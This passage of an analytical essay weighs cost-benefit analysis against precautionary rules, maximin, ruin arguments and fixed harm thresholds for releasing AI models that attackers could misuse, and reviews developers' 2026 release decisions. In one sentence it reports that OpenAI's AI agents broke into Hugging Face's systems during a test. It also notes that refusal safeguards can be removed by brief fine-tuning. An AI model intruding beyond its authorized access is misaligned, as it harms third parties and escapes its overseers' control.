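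Restricting a model has worst cases too, such as lost medical progress and weaker defences. COVID-19 had killed an estimated 22 million people by 2022. If a model could have saved a tenth of the victims of a similar pandemic, withholding it would lead to 2.2 million deaths, a loss of $22 trillion at $10 million per life. If the strong form applied only to new activities, as a supporter could argue, it would favour the status quo. Three narrower rules are meant to avoid the problem by stating which harms take priority.

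### Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm

Under the rule in Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, regulators take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, pairs it with the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators pay to keep a choice open. The case for the catastrophic rule has three parts:

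- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later.
- Risk differs from uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown.

The first two points describe mistakes that a careful cost-benefit analysis would already correct. The points still matter in practice, because a developer has the same incentive to delay precautions as a politician. Revenue from a release arrives at once, while an attack may be years away and harm strangers. Only the point about uncertainty gives a reason to depart from expected values.

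The principle does not specify how much precaution to take. Sunstein has since suggested that a limited extra aversion to catastrophic losses could support modest forms of the principle. One way to apply this is to multiply those losses by a premium before comparing them with the benefits. The planner has to choose the premium, and the evidence on catastrophe aversion gives little support for a large one.

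### Maximin for regulators

Under the maximin rule, a regulator ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maxmin expected utility instead compares each option's average result under its worst probability distribution.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the feared outcome must be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has good reason to take the second.

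In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) defends maximin for AI. Under this rule, if a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case and not wait for better numbers. Tokson is answering the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*, who argued that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of extinction risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. According to Tokson, a majority of AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

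Tokson is right that missing numbers do not justify inaction, but the case for maximin is weaker. Tokson also claims that experts can estimate the probability of extinction by multiplying the chances that AI surpasses people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then displaces us, using precedents such as extinctions caused by invasive species. If those estimates are good enough to use, the regulator has probabilities and does not need maximin. The estimates also concern AI systems with the wrong goals, so they are of little use for assessing misuse.

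Maximin also does not support the policy Tokson favours. Tokson welcomed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most capable models. Such requirements make a catastrophe less likely but leave it possible, so the worst case stays the same. Phillips-Robins makes this objection more generally, arguing that because no policy can rule out a pandemic, a regulator who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer one pandemic policy to another.

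Where one option does avoid the worst case, maximin can be far too cautious. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives over ten years, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Maximin rules out the drug. Yet even if that danger killed 5 million people, the expected loss would be only 50 lives.

Defenders of maximin answer that it applies only when nobody knows the probabilities. Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers are ever in that position, since every decision implies a probability. For example, a developer who thinks the tail index could be 1.5, 1 or 0.5 and releases the model acts as if the probability of 0.5 were below 71%. Sunstein replies to this kind of argument that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. The developer's decision may imply a probability, but it is no evidence that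 the probability is accurate.

Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare in regulation but occurs. Even then, regulators should first ask how much worse the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban, which makes sense only if a loss of $10 million is intolerable.

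Sunstein also warns that a society that followed maximin for every possible catastrophe could run out of money to guard against other dangers, including some with a 90% chance of happening. The world can easily afford to give up the release in the worked example, but 5,000 precautions that each cost as much would use up all world consumption. Sunstein still considers strong measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn.

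### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) recommends forbidding any action that risks ruin unless it is nearly certain to be safe, whatever its benefits. Ruin is a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, most clearly human extinction. The rule applies only when the possible harm is irreversible, fat-tailed and able to spread through the system. Harms that stay local are left to ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis. The paper would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops but treat nuclear energy more leniently, because its possible harm is more limited and better understood.

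They give two reasons for refusing to trade ruin against benefits. One concerns repetition. If each exposure carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 95% after 30,000. Accepting one such risk as reasonable means accepting the next, so they conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable. Their other reason is that ruin lasts forever. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so the harm of ruin is infinite, and any positive probability of it outweighs every finite benefit.

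These two arguments do not fit together well. If ruin is inevitable in the long run, the future that a release puts at risk is not infinite. Suppose all other causes together give humanity a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, so its expected survival is another 10,000 years. World consumption is about $100 trillion a year, and in Jones's growth model a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Without discounting, the expected future is then worth $6 quintillion. A release that brings $20 billion a year would break even at an added extinction risk of 1 in 300 million per year. This limit is very strict but finite, so the planner must again compare costs with benefits. The loss would be infinite only if the value of each future year grew faster than the chance of reaching it fell.

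The repetition argument is a good reason not to judge each release in isolation, but repeated releases do not make ruin certain if the risk shrinks fast enough from one release to the next. If each release carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed twice that of the first release.

There is also a factual dispute about which activities can cause ruin. Parrott Lab, a crop-genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, objects that the case against modified crops depends on an implausible chain of events, in which modified genes make one crop so attractive that farmers plant it everywhere, and a new disease then destroys it and starves humanity. Taleb and colleagues maintain that analysts can tell whether a harm could spread without knowing its details. This is easy to judge for a contagious virus or an explosion. It is much harder for an AI model, because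 it depends on whether the model could help someone make a virus capable of killing nearly everyone, which is a question for biologists.

### Threats that anyone can invent

If a rule ignores probabilities, anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome can decide the case. Expected-value calculations have a related weakness, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money the next day. Pascal refuses because the mugger is unlikely to keep his word. The mugger then raises the promised reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the exchange worthwhile, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

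A cap on losses limits this problem for cost-benefit analysis. With deaths capped at the world's population, an invented threat would block the release in the worked example only if the planner gave it a yearly probability above 1 in 4 million. A planner who followed maximin or the ruin argument literally would have to take every threat seriously, however improbable.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic should exclude invented ones. Phillips-Robins objects that setting a threshold of plausibility requires probabilities, and that anyone who has them might as well do the cost-benefit analysis. The objection is only partly right, because judging that a probability is above one in a million takes much less information than estimating it accurately.

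Ignoring all small probabilities also causes trouble. Phillips-Robins compares saving one life for certain with a 99.999% chance of saving a million. The second is clearly better. Suppose we keep lowering the chance slightly and raising the number of lives enormously, so that each option seems better than the last. Eventually the best option is almost certain to save nobody. A planner must either accept that conclusion or reject a step that looks reasonable.

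Phillips-Robins finds a partial solution in Bayesian reasoning. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is much less likely to be true than a claim that it will save ten. Larger threats count for less if their probability falls faster than their claimed size grows. For harms that follow a power law, this requires a tail index α above 1. Estimates for deaths in epidemics are below 1, so this solution fails for the misuse that worries analysts most.

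Phillips-Robins therefore recommends that US agencies start with cost-benefit analysis but also give a plausible account in words whenever the result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous effects. Under the same rule, a developer who restricted a model because it might lead to a billion deaths would have to explain how an attacker could get from the model's answers to an epidemic of that size. This would expose most invented threats, though it would not settle the probability.

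### Precaution as a choice between two errors

Kaivanto treats precaution about AI as a choice between two errors. A regulator can block a harmless innovation (a type I error) or allow a harmful one (a type II error), and should set the standard of evidence according to what each error costs. The regulator blocks the innovation when

L > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of wrongly blocking / cost of wrongly allowing]

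Here L is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the innovation is harmful than if it is harmless.

In the worked example, suppose the tail index is equally likely to be 1.5, 1 or 0.5, and call the release harmful if the index is 0.5. Wrongly blocking the release then costs about $19.9 billion a year, and wrongly allowing it costs $8.3 billion, a ratio of 2.4. Since a harmless tail is twice as likely as a harmful one, the threshold is 2 × 2.4, or 4.8.

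The quality of the tests also matters. Suppose test results follow a bell curve whether the model is harmful or not, and the two averages lie two standard deviations apart. The best rule then restricts 59% of harmful models and 4% of harmless ones. If the averages lie only half a standard deviation apart, it restricts just 0.2% of harmful models, so the developer releases almost regardless of the results. Poor tests lead to release here because the expected benefits of release exceed the expected costs before any testing. If the expected costs were larger, equally poor tests would lead the developer to restrict almost regardless of the results.

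Kaivanto identifies the weak precautionary principle with that near-automatic ban, which he calls a red light. The green light at the other extreme corresponds to a weak "innovation principle", and under the amber light between them, the regulator waits and monitors. Both weak principles can therefore be part of the same calculation, but their strong forms cannot because they assign an infinite loss to one of the errors. An amber light suits restricted access much better than open weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

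Kaivanto says that the method does not work for general-purpose AI models, because their uses are so open-ended that nobody can list all the possible interventions and the cost of getting each one wrong. For the same reason, he doubts that regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of limited size and length) can handle such models, though they can handle particular applications. The calculation above is possible only because the example assumes a single benefit and three possible tails. In reality, Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute the costs of both errors.

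### Rules for particular uses

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) draws the opposite lesson from uncertainty. Howell argues that nobody can list generative AI's outcomes in advance, because it keeps adapting and people use it within complex societies. Risk-management rules cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell therefore prefers rules for specific uses, compensation for victims, and insurance, so that regulation does not discourage innovation and competition.

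This approach suits chatbot mistakes and many kinds of fraud, where the victims survive and someone can pay them, but it suits a mass-casualty attack much less well. At $10 million per life, an attack that killed 10 million people would cause losses equal to a year of world consumption, which no developer or insurer could pay. Criminals who misuse a model are also unlikely to follow the rules for its use. An engineered epidemic is a foreseeable harm, since Righetti and others have described how one might happen.

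### The worked decision under each rule

The table applies the rules to three versions of the worked release. In the first, the added attacks are conventional, with the α of 1.38 for all terrorist attacks. In the other two, they are epidemics, with an α of 0.62 and a cap of 8 billion deaths. The last column assumes attackers could do the same with a rival's model.

| Rule | Conventional attacks | Epidemics | Epidemics, equivalent rival model |
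|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Release | Release | Release |
| Weak precaution | Release, with cost-effective safeguards | Release, with cost-effective safeguards | Release |
| Strong precaution | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict, unless the developer proves equivalence |
| Catastrophic harm, with a premium on losses | Release, unless the premium is above 550 | Release, unless the premium is above 2.9 | Release |
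| Maximin, taken literally | Restrict | Restrict | Release |
| Maximin under Rawls's conditions | Does not apply | Restrict, if the benefits count as small | Release |
| Ruin argument | Does not apply | Restrict | No answer |

Literal maximin rules out release even for conventional attacks. An attack that killed 3,000 people would cost $30 billion, so the worst year under release would bring a net loss of at least $10 billion, compared with zero under restriction. The developer would therefore give up $20 billion a year in benefits to avoid an expected cost of $36 million. If an equivalent model is available, the worst case has the same number of deaths either way, so the benefits of release decide in its favor. Maximin gives an answer in every column, but that answer depends on whether other developers have already published.

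Conventional attacks don't meet Rawls's conditions, because thousands of past attacks provide rough probabilities and society can survive the losses. For epidemics, the hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains. The benefits come to about $2.50 a year per person worldwide, which seems small, but they could include medical advances that matter a great deal to some patients.

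The ruin argument doesn't apply to conventional attacks because their harm stays local. For epidemics, any real chance of extinction is enough to rule out release under this argument. If the fitted power law held up to the size of the world population, about 1 in 19,000 of the added attacks would be large enough to kill everyone, which is a yearly chance of 1 in 19 million. If an equivalent model is available, that chance remains whether or not the developer releases its own. Withholding the model also leaves a chance of extinction if the model could have helped stop a different epidemic that threatened everyone.

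With any premium between about 3 and 550, the developer would restrict a model that helps people start epidemics and release one that helps only with conventional attacks. Sunstein's principle does not determine the premium, but the developer needs to know only that it falls within this range.

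## Can a fixed harm threshold settle a release decision?

AI developers mostly decide on a release by fixing a level of harm or capability in advance and requiring safeguards once a model reaches it, rather than by using cost-benefit analysis or a precautionary principle. Zhang describes their published safety policies as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed one level, the developer may admit only verified users, and above a higher level it may not release the model publicly at all. A developer can apply such a rule without knowing the average harm of an attack.

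### The thresholds in current frameworks

OpenAI has two documents of this kind. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the frontier AI laws of California and the European Union. That framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and sets a much higher threshold. It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

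These harm thresholds determine which risks count. A model's capabilities determine when safeguards start, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the three leading companies' wording.

| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | It gives novices meaningful help to make known threats |
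| OpenAI, "Critical" | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole engineering work without human help |
| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same, for attackers with low to medium resources |
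| Anthropic | None | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A higher threshold covers help for expert-backed teams with weapons far worse than past catastrophes |

Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, and the company used the same phrase for a new threshold on harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). If misuse harms have a tail index α of 1 or below and no cap, even slight help to attackers adds infinite expected harm, so any model that provides it would cross this threshold.

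Most of these definitions give no probability. In deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm and the strength of the safeguards, and adds a safety margin, but does not list benefits as a factor. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has done so, which resembles a precautionary rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was still very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

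Vague wording has caused trouble for Anthropic too. In April 2026 it said that, on a literal reading of its higher biological threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave significant help. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

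### A limit on the chance of a large harm

A threshold becomes a more precise rule if the developer also sets the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. In the worked example, the release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If death tolls follow a power law, the added yearly chance of an attack that kills more than x people, where x is at least 1,000, is

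0.001 × (1,000/x)^α

This exceedance probability can never be larger than 0.001, so it is finite even when the mean is not.

| α | Chance per year of more than 50 deaths | Chance per year of more than 1 million deaths | Expected cost per year, no cap | Expected cost per year, capped at 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | infinite | $159 million |
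| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | infinite | $28.3 billion |

Suppose the limit on the chance of more than 1 million deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. The release passes at α = 1.5 and α = 1 and fails at α = 0.5, as it does in the capped cost-benefit analysis, but the developer doesn't have to choose a cap. At α = 0.5, raising the cap from 100 million to 8 billion deaths multiplies the expected cost by almost nine, but the chance of more than 1 million deaths only rises from 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 32,000.

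The exceedance probability also changes smoothly around α = 1. When α falls from 1.03 to 0.99, the chance of more than 1 million deaths rises from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 930,000, while the uncapped expected cost jumps from about a third of a billion dollars a year to infinity.

But the limit does not make α easier to estimate. Across the table, the chance of more than 1 million deaths varies by a factor of 1,000, about as much as the capped expected cost. A threshold closer to what experts can judge helps more. Righetti's yearly chance of an epidemic is the chance of more than 10,000 deaths, and the typical reviewer was about ten times less uncertain about it than about expected deaths.

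The threshold also has to be high enough to distinguish between tails. Every attack in the worked example kills at least 1,000 people, so the chance of exceeding the legal line of 50 deaths is 1 in 1,000 at every α. A developer who tested the release only against that line would learn nothing about how likely the largest attacks are.

### What the limit leaves out

Banks have long used a similar limit called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. Critics object that it ignores how large the losses are in that 1% of cases. A trader can satisfy the limit with investments that nearly always earn a little and very rarely lose everything.

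The same is true of death tolls. In the worked example with α = 0.5, the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1 million people is 1 in 32,000. If every such attack killed exactly 1 million people, the expected cost would be about $320 million a year. If the power law instead continues up to 8 billion deaths, such attacks kill 89 million people on average, and the expected cost is $28 billion a year. The limit treats these cases alike, although the $20 billion of access benefits exceeds the cost in the first case but not in the second.

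A developer could also meet the limit without preventing the worst attacks. Suppose a safeguard stops every attack that would kill between 1 million and 10 million people but has no effect on larger ones. At α = 0.5, it removes about two-thirds of the chance of exceeding 1 million deaths, but only 2% of the expected cost.

Finance usually handles this problem with expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond the limit. This works for AI misuse only if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the average loss beyond any limit is infinite, so the developer again needs a cap, and the result depends on it.

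Somebody must also choose the limit. With deaths capped at 8 billion, the worked release breaks even at an α of about 0.53, where the chance of more than 1 million deaths is roughly 1 in 39,000 a year. For this release, a limit set there would lead to the same decisions as cost-benefit analysis. If the model brought only $5 billion a year in access benefits, the matching limit would be about 1 in 87,000. A single limit for all models is therefore too strict for very useful ones and too lenient for those that offer little.

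There is still a good argument for a single limit. Developers earn money from releases and know more than outsiders about their models, so they can easily overstate the benefits of each release. A fixed limit gives them less room to do this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that common minimum thresholds would also reduce the pressure on each company to match its least careful rival.

### A shared threshold for cyberattacks

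*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* translates the companies' thresholds into expected harm so that they can be compared. For cyberattacks, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it estimates the harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add by multiplying the number of extra attempts, their chance of success and the harm per success.

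For phishing that steals login details, 16 million extra attempts with a 12% chance of success and a loss of $10,000 per success give $19.2 billion. The ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an API, which lets other software send it requests. A multiplier then adjusts this total for each type of access.

| Type of access | Multiplier | Added expected harm per year |
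|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $68 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Use inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers are guesses, as the paper states. The intended calculation combines who can get access, how much of the capability they get, how fast they can use it, how often they escape detection, and how much leaks out. The measurements it needs are scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and some may not be public. The paper also leaves out the model's help to defenders. If defensive uses cancelled three-quarters of the harm from the simplest attacks, the public API total would fall to $31 billion.

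Vetting prevents small attacks much more effectively than the large ones in the tail. The multiplier for vetted users is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. On the paper's figures, moving from public to vetted access cuts the total added harm by more than 99%, but the share caused by the two most capable groups of attackers rises from about 0.4% to almost 4%.

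The model cannot capture a fat tail, because it gives every successful attack of one kind the same cost, at most $10 billion. If the average cost of a success were infinite, every type of access with a multiplier above zero would have infinite expected harm, so the multipliers could not rank them. The multipliers can still scale the probability that harm exceeds a threshold. For the worked release with α at 0.5, the chance of more than 1 million deaths is 1 in 32,000 a year over a public API, 1 in 16,000 with open weights, and about 1 in 350,000 for vetted users if we apply the multiplier for states.

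The paper compares its totals with the $1 billion of damage in California's law. To stay below that, safeguards would have to cut the harm to 1.5% of its level under public access. But the legal figure applies to a single incident, while the paper's totals are yearly sums over millions of mostly small crimes. The paper acknowledges this and uses the figure only as a rough reference. The figure also doesn't account for benefits. With the α of 0.62 for epidemics, the release in the worked example has an expected cost of $6.8 billion a year, so a yearly limit of $1 billion would block it despite benefits of $20 billion.

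The minimum threshold the paper finally proposes does not depend on these sums. A model meets it if, with a fixed computing budget, it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network at least some of the time. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no earlier model had done so. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This does not work, because a single success always puts the lower end of the interval it uses (Clopper–Pearson) above zero. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive rate would solve the problem.

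The threshold also tracks the skill that matters for serious intrusions, while most of the estimated harm comes from simple fraud and malware. The paper estimates that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion a year in harm under public access.

For biological weapons, the paper proposes no threshold yet. Investigators have never observed the number of sophisticated attacks, their success rate or their death tolls, so nobody can check an estimate of them. The closest thing to a usable measurement is Anthropic's trials of how much a model improves people's laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so a result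 of 1.97 is very little evidence that the true value was below 2.

### Thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues adapt thresholds to models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Their framework, from November 2026, distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings. Whether a model crosses a line depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another with weaker defences.

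An open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, for two reasons. Attackers can remove its safeguards, so developers should judge it by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make. Developers also cannot restrict who uses it. A skilled team may remove the safeguards and publish the result, which people with no special skill can then download.

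Each model falls into one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures outside the developer's control remain, such as better defences. The yellow zone therefore matters most. Tse and colleagues warn that current methods of making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge often fail after a few steps of extra training, in one case with only ten unrelated examples. They consider removing hazardous material from the training data more durable, but users can still give that material to the finished model.

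Under the framework, developers make a holistic judgement about whether the benefits of openness outweigh the added risk. The framework sets no numerical limits of its own and does not specify how large a benefit would justify a yellow-zone release. Relying on holistic judgement is reasonable given the evidence, but two developers could apply the framework honestly and put the same model in different zones.

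### Access decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Zhang presents this as an example of a company acting on a high threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, though, Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Earlier versions of its policy had put off defining one, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, so the caution was understandable, but it came from a judgement outside the published rules. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes, but none for cyberattacks.

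OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Mythos Preview. It classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. GPT-5.5 did worse than Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack, yet only GPT-5.5 triggered a formal threshold.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's coming model Astra might reach Critical, the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework. On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were now near the critical thresholds it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The month before, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a test.

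In September, OpenAI announced in its post *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It released a public version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks and gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities. This kept most of the benefits of public access while withholding the most dangerous capabilities. Crossing the threshold led to the extra safeguards, but it did not determine which capabilities OpenAI should withhold, or from whom.

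OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company delays models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

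Anthropic rewrote its threshold for biological weapons, and OpenAI its whole framework, as their models approached the existing thresholds. New evidence is a good reason to revise a threshold, and OpenAI strengthened its monitoring at the same time. But a threshold restrains a developer much less if the developer can change it just as it starts to matter, and the clauses about rivals' models already allow exceptions.

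Neither company appears to have published a comparison of the costs and benefits of these decisions, though a few relevant figures are public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the delay of Mythos in defence of the company's record, and agrees that the delay and similar choices cost Anthropic a good deal. These are costs to the developer. The loss to users who had to wait and the expected harm avoided by waiting would both be larger parts of the calculation.

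Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as if the chance of disaster were fixed. Developers can change that chance through their safeguards and tests, so they should also ask how to build AI. This is a fair objection to a single yes-or-no calculation, but cost-benefit analysis can just as easily compare several ways of releasing a model. Vetted access, a filtered public version and a delay each have their own benefits and harms from misuse.

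Delaying the example release by three months would give up $5 billion in access benefits. It would avoid about $7.1 billion in expected misuse costs if α is 0.5, but only about $40 million if α is 1.
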